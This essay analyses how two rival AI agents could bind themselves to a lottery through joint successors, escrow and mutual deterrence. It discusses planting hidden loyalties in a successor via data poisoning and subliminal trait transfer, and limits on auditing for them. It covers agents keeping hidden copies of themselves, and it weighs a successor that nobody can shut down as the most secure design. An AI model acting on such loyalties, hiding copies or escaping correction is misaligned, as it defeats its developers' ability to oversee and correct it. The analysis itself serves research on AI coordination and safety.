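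Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers policies that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would make one party better off without making the other worse off. If a machine can choose among policies at random, a policy is Pareto optimal only if it maximizes some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities. The 60:40 draw maximizes the sum when the weights are equal, but so does every other draw, including one that always gives the site to A. The successor therefore can't work out from the weights which odds to use.

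Critch acknowledges this limitation and suggests adjusting the utility functions slightly so that each pair of weights determines a single policy. That can't work for A and B, because with only two outcomes, the expected values of all possible draws lie on a straight line, whatever utilities the agents assign to the outcomes.

The agents can instead write the draw into the successor's specification. In Critch's model, a machine can generate a random number before it does anything else, use it to choose a policy, and follow that policy from then on. A and B could build a successor that selects one of two goals this way, with a 60% chance of selecting the goal that gives A the site. After the draw, the successor wants the winner to have the site as strongly as the winner did, and it has no more reason than any other agent to change its goal.

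The draw should cover only the site. Suppose A and B each own other property worth 0.5 to its owner and nothing to the rival, and a war would leave this property unharmed. The table compares war with two versions of the draw:

| Arrangement | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| War over the site | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| The draw decides whose goals govern everything | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| The draw decides only who gets the site | 1.10 | 0.90 |

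If the successor adopted the winner's whole utility function, it would neglect the loser's other property, and both sides would be better off fighting. The successor's goal should therefore protect the loser's remaining interests, whichever side wins.

### A successor that values fair chances

A and B might prefer to build a successor that holds the draw because it cares about giving both sides a chance. They may also build one like this by accident, if they train it on human judgements about fairness. Such a successor might keep drawing again after the first result.

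In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that society should maximize a weighted sum of individual utilities if three assumptions hold. Segal lists them in *randomization and fairness axioms and objections*: individuals maximize expected utility, society does too, and society prefers one option to another if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the reverse. In 1967, Peter Diamond objected that this rule does not account for fair chances. If two patients need the only available kidney and the weighted sum is the same whoever gets it, tossing a coin scores no better than giving it directly to one of them. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both patients a chance.

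A successor could share that preference. Suppose it values giving the site to either side at 0.5, but adds 0.1 for settling the matter by a 60:40 draw. The draw then scores 0.6, so the successor holds it, and A wins. Giving A the site now scores 0.5 and holding a new draw scores 0.6, so the successor draws again, and it will do the same after every result.

Mark Machina illustrated this problem in 1989 with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than choose. Before the toss, Benjamin gets her to write down that she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat. He loses, shows her the note and demands another toss. Machina expects her to reply that he has had his chance.

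Her reply is consistent if she cares about the chances the children have already had, because Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is then a different outcome from Abigail getting it with no toss. The successor needs the same kind of preference, so that B can't use its sense of fairness to get another draw. If the successor adds 0.1 only for giving the site to the winner of the first fair draw, handing the site to A scores 0.6. A second draw scores only 0.56, because B would win it 40% of the time and the successor would then lose the bonus.

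If the successor also favours one side, the bonus for honouring the draw must be larger than the difference between the two sides' weights. With weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, it must be more than 0.2. If B wins the draw, giving A the site still scores 0.6. A bonus of 0.1 would raise the score for giving B the site only to 0.5, so the successor would break the agreement.

Economists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether preferences like the mother's are rational. Expected utility theory requires separability, which means that the value of one branch of a gamble doesn't depend on what might have happened on another. Bradley and Stefánsson note in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that critics of non-separable preferences have mostly accused people who dislike risk or ambiguity of being inconsistent over time, and that a similar charge applies to people who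 value fairness. The successor can answer the charge by remembering the first draw, but then it has to keep a reliable record. If someone loyal to B could erase the record, the successor would hold another draw without knowing about the first.

The moral case for drawing lots also fits A and B imperfectly. Bradley and Stefánsson explain that the judgement in Diamond's favour concerns an impartial distributor and two people with an equal claim to an indivisible good, but A's 60% chance comes from its military strength. A successor with a strong sense of fairness might conclude that the claims are equal and hold a 50:50 draw instead. A would still accept those odds, since it needs only a 42% chance, but it had not agreed to them. A successor that selects one of two goals at random has no opinion about the claims and does not need to remember that there was a fair chance.

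### When the parties expect different things

So far, A and B have agreed about the facts. When they disagree, Critch's main theorem shows that an efficient successor should shift its priorities over time, even without a lottery.

In his example, Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure it will see a green one. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

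A robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum after seeing the cake cannot carry out this bet. Whatever the colour, it gives everything to Bob if Alice's weight is below one-third, splits the cake if her weight is between one-third and two-thirds, and gives everything to Alice if her weight is above two-thirds. At exactly one-third or two-thirds, two of these options tie, but breaking the tie by colour still leaves either Alice or Bob with at most 20.

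Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal machine must instead choose its actions by adding up, for each party, three numbers multiplied together:

starting weight × probability the party gave to what the machine has since seen × the party's expected utility.

The joint successor calculates each party's expected utility from that party's own beliefs. Suppose the successor is a robot that starts by weighting Alice and Bob equally. Alice gave a red cake a probability of 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.1. When the robot sees a red cake, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice's weight is now nine times Bob's, so the robot gives her the cake. A scientist similarly becomes more confident in the theory that better predicted the data, but here the party with the better prediction gains influence over what the robot tries to achieve.

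Dai proposed in 2008 that the merged AI should average the two sides' beliefs as well as their utilities. Averaging the beliefs would lose the gain from the bet. With equal weights, the robot would split the cake and leave Alice and Bob with 20 each.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) restates the theorem and shows that Harsanyi's formula is the special case in which the parties share the same beliefs. Parties with the same beliefs always give the same probability to whatever the machine sees, so the weights never shift. Mongin and Pivato (2018) describe the underlying difficulty in terms of timing. Society can respect what everyone prefers before they know how things will turn out, or what everyone prefers afterwards. The two are compatible when the probabilities are known, but they can conflict when people have to rely on their own judgement. Alice and Bob, for example,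 both like their bet beforehand, although they know that one of them must be wrong.

A joint successor built as the theorem describes could serve A and B better than a lottery. Suppose A thinks the chance of rain at the site tomorrow is 80%, and B thinks it is 20%. The successor starts with weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, then multiplies each by the probability that side gave to the weather that occurs. After rain, the weights are 0.48 for A and 0.08 for B, so the successor gives A the site. After a dry day they are 0.12 and 0.32, so it gives B the site. By its own beliefs, each side has an 80% chance of getting the site, compared with 60% for A and 40% for B in the lottery.

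But an agent that loses a bet is in the same position as one that loses a draw. Critch and Russell are hopeful about such contracts only if the parties are still willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. Their model gives the parties no later chance to refuse, and they leave cases where the parties keep some control over the machine to future work. A and B would therefore have to complete the handover before the weather was known, just as they would before a draw.

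They would also need to know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If A learns that B has studied the local forecasts, A should probably change its own estimate rather than bet against B. Critch suggests that a party might give up some of its weight in exchange for such information. He also warns that parties may misstate their beliefs or exaggerate how well they would do without an agreement. A random draw with fixed odds avoids at least the problem of misstated beliefs, because nobody has to report an opinion about the draw.

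### Disputes over the specification

The agents still have to agree on what to build. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, compares this with two friends choosing a concert, when one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Both would rather go together than alone, but they may end up alone because neither gives way. For A and B, any draw that gives A between a 42% and a 72% chance of winning is better than war, but A wants 72% and B wants 42%.

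A formula for a fair compromise doesn't necessarily help, because different formulas favour different sides and the agents then have to bargain over which one to use. Torges calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". Greater intelligence doesn't remove the problem, since both agents may understand the situation perfectly and still want different terms.

A joint successor also needs a far longer specification than a draw. A and B must decide what it should do if the site burns down, how much it should spend on defence and how it should treat third parties. Each answer may favour one side. Critch points out that the parties are more likely to give up and build separate systems if bargaining over a shared one is difficult.

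Torges thinks that today's developers may find it easier to agree than their more capable successors would, because they know less about which terms would benefit them. Suppose two developers each think their agent is equally likely to end up as A, the stronger agent, or as B. War is then worth 0.35 to each developer, and a lottery whose odds match the agents' strength is worth 0.50. Neither developer has a reason to argue for odds that favour A until it learns that its own agent is A.

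The developers could also agree on features that make their separate systems less likely to fight, such as similar training environments. Torges thinks a single joint system is preferable from an altruistic point of view, but sees at least weak reasons why developers would choose separate ones. A joint system prevents bargaining between AI systems only if every developer takes part. If a third developer stays out, the successor may face the same dispute.

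### Hidden loyalties planted in training

A and B can each read the successor if they write it as a conventional program. But if they train a neural network, either side could try to give it a secret loyalty, for instance by contributing data that trains it to favour that side in some rare situation. Dai's claim that a new AI is easier to verify than an old one is then only partly true. Both sides can watch the training from the beginning, so the successor can't have an undisclosed history, but they can't find out everything the network has learned from the data just by watching.

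Two results from 2025 suggest that such sabotage could be hard to detect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included a small number of altered documents. About 250 were enough to make the models produce nonsense whenever a certain phrase appeared. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest but needed no more altered documents, which made up about 0.00016% of its training text.

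So B can't protect itself just by limiting A to a small share of the data. But a plan to favour A over B in a dispute is more complicated than producing nonsense, and planting it might take many more documents or leave clearer traces.

Inspecting the data may not be enough either. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything suspicious and trained a second model on the rest. The second model then named owls as its favourite animal in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12%. A similar procedure passed on harmful tendencies.

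The trait generally passed from one model to another only when both came from the same starting model or closely matched ones. A and B should therefore not start the successor from A's weights and then train it on data that A has written, even if the data looks harmless. Starting from new random weights would make this kind of transfer less likely, but it would cost far more than fine-tuning an existing model and would not stop either side from slipping altered documents into the training data.

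B should refuse the settlement if it thinks the successor is more than 30% likely to secretly serve A, the same limit as for a rigged draw. Suppose B initially puts that probability at 40%. The best tool that Sheshadri and colleagues tested in 2026 had a detection rate of 58.0%. If an audit with that rate found nothing, B's estimate would fall to about 22%. Ordinary conversation succeeded 35.5% of the time, so a clean result would lower the estimate only to just over 30%, slightly above the limit.

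The agents can reduce the danger by using a trained network for as little as possible. A short program that both sides can read could run the draw, record the result and select which of two instructions to send to the forces. The network would still have to carry out the instruction, so a hidden loyalty in the network could do harm, but it couldn't change who had won.

### Resources held back

Dai's proposal assumes that the agents transfer all their assets, but each has a reason to keep some back. Suppose, as before, that A has 60 units of force, B has 40, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total force. If B secretly keeps 10 units and loses the draw, it faces a successor with 90. Its chance of taking the site is then 10%, so fighting is worth 0.07 to whatever remains of B, which is a quarter of its value before the handover but still above zero.

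The successor can use the loser's other property to deter such an attack. It can keep using B's property, worth 0.5, for B's purposes unless B's hidden forces attack. B would then risk losing far more by attacking than it could gain. This gives the agents a second reason to let the draw decide only who gets the site.

As with rewriting, B might also have kept a hidden copy of itself, which could wait to act until the successor was busy with another enemy. Even if B honestly shut itself down, its owner could train a new agent.

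### The handover interval

The most dangerous time may be after one side has transferred its forces and before the other has. If A transfers first and the successor will not act until both sides have finished, B can keep its 40 units and take the site unopposed. That is worth 1 to B, compared with the 0.40 it expects from the draw. A can foresee this and will refuse to go first, and B will refuse for the same reason.

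The agents can remove much of this temptation by giving the successor a fallback. If one agent fails to transfer its forces, the successor fights for the other with everything that other agent has given it. Breaking the agreement then leads to an ordinary war, which is worth 0.28 to B and 0.42 to A, less than each would get by completing the transfer.

This assumes that forces are as effective during the handover as before it, but they may be out of action while the successor takes command. If half of A's forces are unavailable, B's 40 units face 30, so B has a 57% chance of winning and war is worth 0.40 to it, the same as the draw. If more than half are unavailable, B should attack. War is better than the draw for A only if fewer than 10 of B's 40 units are working. B can therefore safely transfer up to three-quarters of its forces at once, while A should transfer no more than half.

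Smaller batches are safer for both. After each side has transferred half its forces, the successor has 50 units, A has 30 and B has 20. If the successor defends whichever side is attacked, an attack by B would face 80 units, and war would be worth only 0.14 to B. From then on the successor grows stronger with every transfer, and it can eventually make both old agents shut down without relying on either to go first.

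The agents can't transfer everything in batches, however. The site has only one controller at a time, and the same may be true of a master key or a legal right. The agents could wait to transfer these until the successor has most of the forces. Until then, they would also have to keep either side from stealing or altering the successor, perhaps by holding its weights in joint custody.

The fallback has its own drawbacks. To fight well for A, the successor needs to know A's plans and weaknesses, and B will see them when it inspects the successor. If the talks then collapse, A may be worse off than if they had never started. The successor also has to decide when a late transfer counts as a refusal. A broken connection could start a war if the deadline is too short, but a long deadline could give an agent time to prepare an attack.

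### Agents with no separate utility function

All the proposals to merge goals assume that A's and B's goals are in a form that can be combined. Dai's later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, suggests that AIs may cooperate more easily than humans because they can combine their utility functions. In the discussion that followed, a critic objected that even an AI that behaves as if it maximizes utility may have no explicit utility function. Its goals might be spread through a neural network in a way that is hard to write down.

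Dai replied that the agents could do this without writing down their utility functions. They could isolate the parts of their networks that encode those functions and train a successor to maximize a weighted average of the two outputs. He conceded that they would probably have to understand something of how those parts work to bargain over the weighting. Some AIs' goals might be too entangled with the rest of the network to isolate, but he expected that AIs with separable goals could be nearly as intelligent and would outcompete them by merging and cooperating better.

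The second part of this reply is a prediction about which AIs will exist in the long run. It doesn't help two agents that have entangled goals and are already in a dispute. It also depends on separable designs being almost as capable as entangled ones, which nobody has shown. No existing AI systems can merge in the way Dai describes.

The objection is much less serious for a lottery over a single site than for a full merger. A successor that gives the site to the winner needs instructions about who may use the site and how to protect the loser's other property. It doesn't need either agent's complete utility function or have to compare A's utility with B's. If the winner continues to exist under restrictions that prevent it from attacking, it can decide for itself what to do with the site. But the more the successor has to do on behalf of agents that have shut down, the more it needs to know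 about what they wanted.

Dai's post *Strategic implications* raises another obstacle. Developers may want an AI to be corrigible, which means that humans can shut down or change both the AI and any successor it builds. The post argues that such an AI seemingly couldn't merge with one that is not corrigible, or not corrigible in the same way. If only A's developer could stop the joint successor, that developer could shut it down whenever B won the draw and then restart A. If either developer could stop it, the loser's developer could veto the result. Requiring both to agree would protect the winner, but the loser's developer could then refuse to help shut down a successor that had started to malfunction. The settlement would be most secure if nobody could stop the successor, but then the developers couldn't correct a mistake in it.

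## Whether these mechanisms remove the enforcement problem or move it

A sceptic could accept that these mechanisms restrain the loser and still deny that they solve the problem. A no longer has to trust B to concede, but it now has to trust a custodian, a blockchain's validators or whoever trained the joint successor. The argument that enforcement has only moved has four premises:

1. After the draw, someone still gains by undoing the result.
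2. Agents or devices run every mechanism that prevents this.
3. Devices need agents to protect them.
4. Those agents need a reason to comply.

If they comply only because other agents would punish them, the others need a reason too, and the chain never ends.

In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Hurwicz (2007) traces this regress to the Roman poet Juvenal. He separates the legal game, in which players make only the moves that the rules allow, from the true game, in which they can also break the rules. In an equilibrium of the legal game, no player gains by switching to another legal move, but a player may still gain by making an illegal one. The commitment devices in the folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues likewise hold A and B to a lottery only in a game where nobody can tamper with the devices.

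Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016), in *Laws and Authority*, make a similar point about law. They imagine a "Game of Life" that includes everyone and everything they can do, where only the laws of physics determine the outcome. Passing a law doesn't change what anyone can do in this game or what happens if they do it, so the possible equilibria stay the same. By this reasoning, a lottery agreement works only if it comes with a physical change, or if it affects what someone wants or what the parties expect of each other.

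### Testing the premises

The loser of a bare lottery gains by undoing it, since fighting is worth 0.28 to B and 0.42 to A. But an agent that has stopped wanting the prize gains nothing by undoing the lottery. Mailath and colleagues note that people may likewise obey a law out of guilt or fear of God, but their analysis excludes such motives. Rewriting an AI agent might change its wants more thoroughly than guilt changes a person's. However, the agent's owner may still want the prize and may be able to replace the agent.

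Agents or devices clearly run every one of these mechanisms. Even a rewritten agent's new values are numbers stored on a machine, and someone with access to it can change them.

The claim that devices need protection is weaker, because a device needs no guard if defeating it would not be worthwhile for anyone. Hurwicz mentions spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit, and a custom among some tribes in Washington state of leaving a culprit on an island too far from shore to swim back. A driver could lay a plank over the spikes, so an attendant may have to check them occasionally. The island needs no guard unless someone might rescue the culprit by boat.

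Agents need a reason to comply, but their reasons needn't form an endless chain. In another of Hurwicz's examples, one guard watches a treasure, a second watches the first, and a third watches the second. If the first guard also watches the third, and being watched is enough to keep a guard honest, no fourth guard is needed.

The regress argument therefore doesn't prove that enforcement is impossible. It does show that enforcement must eventually depend on something other than another enforcer.

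### An irreversible physical change

Destroying weapons before the draw achieves little if both sides do it equally. If A and B each scrap 90% of their forces, B still has 40% of what remains and the same chance of winning a war. To make the loser concede, the destruction has to weaken the loser more than the winner, so it can't happen until the result is known.

A device could hold both sides' forces and destroy the loser's as soon as the draw ends. The parties would then have to trust the device only until that moment, whereas a custodian may have to stay honest for years. But if the forces have other uses, the loser gives those up too. Suppose each side's forces are worth y to it for other purposes, and a war would leave that value intact. B loses the draw 60% of the time, so the lottery is worth 0.40 − 0.6y to B. B prefers the lottery to war as long as y is below 0.20. A's limit is 0.45,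 because A loses less often.

The loser may also be able to rebuild, so destroying its forces settles the dispute only if the winner can strengthen its position before the loser rearms. Shutting down both agents and replacing them with a joint successor is a more complete change, but an owner with a hidden copy of its agent could reverse even that.

### An enforcer with little to gain

Hurwicz calls a guardian an "intervenor" if their ethics rule out corruption and they have enough power or standing to discourage it in others. He thinks such people are rare but exist, and that well-functioning societies try to choose judges and rulers from among them. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes what would amount to an artificial intervenor. Decision-makers would write a constitution, then give an artificial general intelligence the goal of enforcing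 it, and then the power to do so.

A and B can accept up to an 18% chance that an enforcer would steal everything, because the lottery is still better for them than war. A single enforcer with a 20% chance of being corrupt is slightly too risky. If a second enforcer can stop the first, and has its own independent 20% chance of being corrupt, the risk falls to 4%. A and B can stop adding enforcers once the risk is low enough, without being certain that any of them is honest.

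But corrupt guardians may work together. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and gave a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a share to their own supervisors. Higher judicial officials eventually set up a sting operation, which also advanced their careers.

In the running example, a corrupt custodian could share the 1.70 it holds with its supervisors. Suppose the custodian and each supervisor would lose 0.50 by taking part in the theft. With two supervisors, the group would lose 1.50 in total, so all three could still profit. With three supervisors, the group would lose 2.00, which is more than the 1.70 it could share. Four guardians (the custodian and three supervisors) are therefore enough to deter the theft, provided that someone outside the group would impose these losses.

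### An arrangement that everyone prefers to uphold

The threat of such losses can come from people's expectations of how others will behave. Mailath and colleagues give the example of a tax of 12.27% of income. People pay because they expect judges to sentence them to jail if they don't. Judges and jailers do their part because they could otherwise face dismissal or jail themselves, so no one above the whole system has to enforce it. Hurwicz gives voters a similar role in a democracy, since guardians protect voters, who can vote out the guardians' supervisors.

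Suppose A and B have several neighbours, which agree to boycott either side if it refuses to accept a lost draw. Each boycott lowers the defector's payoff by 0.10 and the neighbour's by 0.02. A neighbour that refuses to take part loses 0.05, because the others boycott it too. As long as each neighbour expects the others to take part, it does better by joining them. Three neighbours are then enough to deter B, and five to deter A.

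But a neighbour that expects the others to do nothing also does better by doing nothing, since it saves 0.02 and nobody punishes it. The boycott agreement is therefore consistent with two opposite outcomes, and its wording doesn't determine which one happens.

Mailath and colleagues describe real laws that failed in this way. During the Second World War, the United States imprisoned Japanese Americans and took their property despite the constitutional guarantee of due process, and the courts allowed it. Connecticut long had a ban on contraceptives that almost everyone ignored. Basu, in *The republic of beliefs*, a World Bank working paper, links the failure of laws that look good on paper to people's beliefs and expectations. Dasgupta and Radoniqi (2023), in *Republic of beliefs*, tested Basu's idea in an experiment and concluded that introducing an anti-corruption law may not be enough to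 produce the intended behaviour.

A blockchain's records also depend on what its users expect of each other, so users can agree to reverse them. AI agents may find it harder than people to form shared expectations. Goldstein argues that humans and AI systems may lack focal points, the obvious similarities that lead each side to expect the other to respect the same limits. A and B might also lack focal points if they come from very different developers.

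This kind of enforcement also works only if enough outside parties have something to withhold. If A and B hold nearly all the power, or the prize would make its holder self-sufficient, a boycott won't deter the loser.

### How moving the problem can help

The parties may be able to move the enforcement problem to a time when it is easier to solve, even if they can't eliminate it. Before the draw, both sides still prefer a working lottery to war, and either can call off the lottery if it catches the other faking a commitment. After the draw, discovering that the loser plans to fight doesn't make the loser concede.

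Dealing with the enforcement problem early requires abilities that agents may not yet have. Clifton and colleagues warn that early AI systems may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can design successors or inspect each other's inner workings. Building a more transparent successor may also take so long that an agent falls behind its rival.

The parties can also move the problem from the loser to someone with less reason to defect, though some mechanisms move it to someone with more. A custodian, for example, can steal far more than the loser could get by fighting. The table uses the figures from the running example to compare the main opportunities to defect, with each gain measured against keeping the agreement.

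| Mechanism | Who could defect | When | Possible gain | What the parties must verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare lottery | The loser | After the draw | 0.28 for B, 0.42 for A | No check would make the loser concede |
| Rewriting | An agent that fakes its change | Before the draw | 0.168 for either side | The training, its effect and which system will act |
| Rewriting | The loser's owner, by restoring an old copy | After the draw | Up to 0.28 for B's owner, 0.42 for A's | That no usable copy remains |
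| Escrow | The custodian | While it holds the deposits | Up to 1.70 | What the custodian could take and what it would lose |
| Smart contract | Anyone who finds a flaw in the code | While the contract holds the stakes | Up to 1.70 for an outsider | The code |
| Smart contract | Anyone who can bias or reverse the result | During or after the draw | Up to the whole prize, worth 1 | The source of randomness and who controls the chain |
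| Joint successor | A side that plants a hidden loyalty | During training | 0.60 for B, 0.40 for A | The data, the training and the finished system |
| Joint successor | The side that transfers its forces last | During the handover | Up to 0.60 for B, 0.40 for A | Each transfer, and what the successor does if one fails |

The danger depends on more than the size of the gain from cheating. The loser of a bare lottery can attack openly, whereas cheating in most of the other cases requires secrecy, skill or control of a particular system.

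Whether a mechanism is worth using also depends on what happens when it fails. Suppose it fails with probability e. If failure only leads to the war that A and B would have fought anyway, B expects 0.40(1 − e) + 0.28e, which is better than war unless failure is certain. But if failure means that someone steals the prize and all the collateral, B can accept only about an 18% chance of failure. An unreliable mechanism may therefore be worth trying if the parties can recover their deposits when it fails. Forethought similarly argues that parties can accept some risk of a deal falling apart if the deal is attractive enough, especially if they can get back what they staked.

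### Growing in step

Forethought also proposes an arrangement that does not rely on a single act of compliance. Two powers agree to grow in proportion, keeping roughly their current balance. If one grows too fast or tries to take a larger share of future resources, the other retaliates. Each keeps the agreement because it values continued cooperation.

When the stakes can be divided, dividing them may be much better than holding a lottery. In Forethought's example, the winner of a race would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser would have 1, while each side values every tenfold increase equally. An even chance of winning is then worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, but an equal division gives each side 5,000. A lottery for everything would avoid the losses from racing, but the gamble would be just as risky.

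Growing in step works only if each side can observe the other's resources and capabilities, no single defection can be decisive, and both sides care enough about future cooperation.

The first and third conditions are connected. Suppose peace is worth 0.03 a year more to B than hostility, cheating gains it another 0.10 a year until A notices, and B values each year at 90% of the one before. If A notices after two years, B gains 0.19 by cheating and loses future peace worth 0.24, so it keeps the agreement. If A takes three years to notice, B gains 0.27 and loses 0.22, so it cheats. If B were less patient and valued each year at only 70% of the one before, it would cheat even if A noticed after one year.

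Sudden shifts in power can also lead to war. By Powell's threshold of about 43 percentage points, if A cares enough about the future, it would attack first if B's chance of winning a war were about to rise from 40% to 90%, but could wait if it would rise only to 80%.

Goldstein expects such shifts to be a particular problem in conflicts between humans and AI, because AI systems may suddenly gain new abilities or start improving themselves. He suggests limiting how quickly their capabilities can grow. Forethought also worries that one side might build up decisive technologies without the other noticing.

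Even with balanced growth, both sides may have to keep paying for their forces. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* lists continuous losses from arms races among the harms of lacking enforceable commitments. Powell points out that a state may prefer war if deterring an attack indefinitely would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. If a war would let the winner disarm, and each year is worth 90% of the one before, B's gain from peace would disappear once its forces cost more than 0.012 a year, and A's would disappear above 0.018.

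Growing in step could help to enforce a lottery over a single site, although it can't divide the site. If B lost, it would concede as long as continued cooperation over other resources were worth at least 0.031 a year to it, starting the following year. The threshold for A is about 0.047. This works only if winning the site doesn't give the winner enough power to ignore the loser afterwards.

### Binding threats

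Forethought suggests discouraging cheating by giving the decision to retaliate to AI systems that would follow through even after deterrence had failed. But a side could use the same technology to make threats for its own gain. Clifton and colleagues warn that slightly better commitment devices could increase the losses from conflict, because they might encourage more threats without making every threat succeed.

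Suppose A can damage property worth 0.50 to B, losing 0.10 itself, and threatens to do so unless B gives up the site without a draw. If B gave in, A's payoff would rise from 0.60 to 1. If A can't bind itself, it has no reason to carry out the threat after B refuses. If A can bind itself, but B doesn't believe that it can and refuses, A does the damage and they hold the draw as planned.

| Chance that B believes the threat | A's expected gain from making it | Expected cost of damage to both sides |
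|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.05, so A doesn't threaten | 0 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 0.375 | 0.03 |

As the threat becomes more credible, the expected damage first increases and then decreases. Even if the threat always succeeds, B loses its 40% chance of getting the site. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that the two sides' demands may also be incompatible if both make binding demands before seeing each other's.

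A device that takes effect only if both sides consent can hold them to a lottery without helping one threaten the other. Self-modification is harder to limit in this way, because an agent that can rewrite itself to honor a lottery may also be able to rewrite itself to carry out a threat.

### Mistakes that nobody can correct

A mechanism strong enough to restrain a determined loser may also trap both parties in a bad agreement. Forethought's article on the trajectory of the future lists AGI-enforced institutions among developments that could have extremely persistent effects. The article predicts these developments without much confidence, but argues that they are likely enough to justify work on steering them in a better direction.

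Forethought's paper on early agreements distinguishes regret over an outcome from the discovery that the original decision was unwise. The loser of a draw will regret the result, but that alone doesn't make the agreement a mistake. A better reason to release a party is that it misunderstood what it was staking. In the 1990s, for example, the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Many people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums.

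One safeguard is to limit how much a party can stake, perhaps to 10% of its eventual claim on future resources. Another is to make the agreement temporary. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty, for instance, allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But if one party has become stronger by the time of the review, it can demand better terms, and both may start racing for power before the review. A time limit is especially risky in a lottery, because the loser could wait until the agreement expired and then fight.

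The parties could also let a future AI model void the agreement if it was unwise given what they could have known when they made it. Every loser would then have a reason to appeal. If the model wrongly voided 10% of each party's losses and ordered a new draw each time, B's chance of winning would stay at 40%. If it voided 20% of A's losses but only 10% of B's, B's chance would fall to about 37%.

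Such errors might be tolerable while a custodian still holds the site. But if the winner has already moved in, someone may have to force it out, and the parties would again need a way to enforce the decision.

### Renegotiation after the draw

A and B could also try to correct a mistake by renegotiating, but the winner would seldom agree to reopen the draw. If A has won a prize worth 1, a new 60:40 draw would reduce its expected value to 0.60. In general, a new draw that gave B a chance x of winning would reduce A's expected value by x. Unless B can offer something in return, A has no reason to consent.

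If B can still fight, however, A might prefer to offer B a second draw with a 28% chance of winning, because war would leave A with only 0.42. The second draw would be worth 0.72 to A if B accepted the result. But B would probably lose again, and would then have the same reason to fight as before. A payment between 0.28 and 0.58 would leave both sides better off than war, provided A could afford it and B couldn't demand another payment later.

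When the original result is binding, A and B can safely allow changes that both of them approve. For example, they could agree to close a site that turned out to be dangerous, and the winner could still refuse a new draw. However, B might threaten A's other property to get A's consent. If nobody could change the agreement, that threat would achieve nothing.

Joint consent can also weaken the penalties for defection. Suppose a device will destroy B's collateral of 0.28 if B attacks. Once B has attacked, A gains nothing from destroying the collateral, so B can offer A a share of it for agreeing to cancel the penalty. If they divide it equally, B loses only 0.14, which is too little to deter it. For the penalty to work, B would have to post 0.56 and A 0.84.

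If the collateral goes to the winner instead, A would lose 0.28 by agreeing to cancel the penalty, so it has no reason to agree. A threat to destroy the site is much less reliable, because after an attack both sides would rather fight over the site than see it destroyed, so they would agree to cancel the threat. A and B should therefore allow joint changes to how the winner uses the site, but not to a penalty that destroys something.
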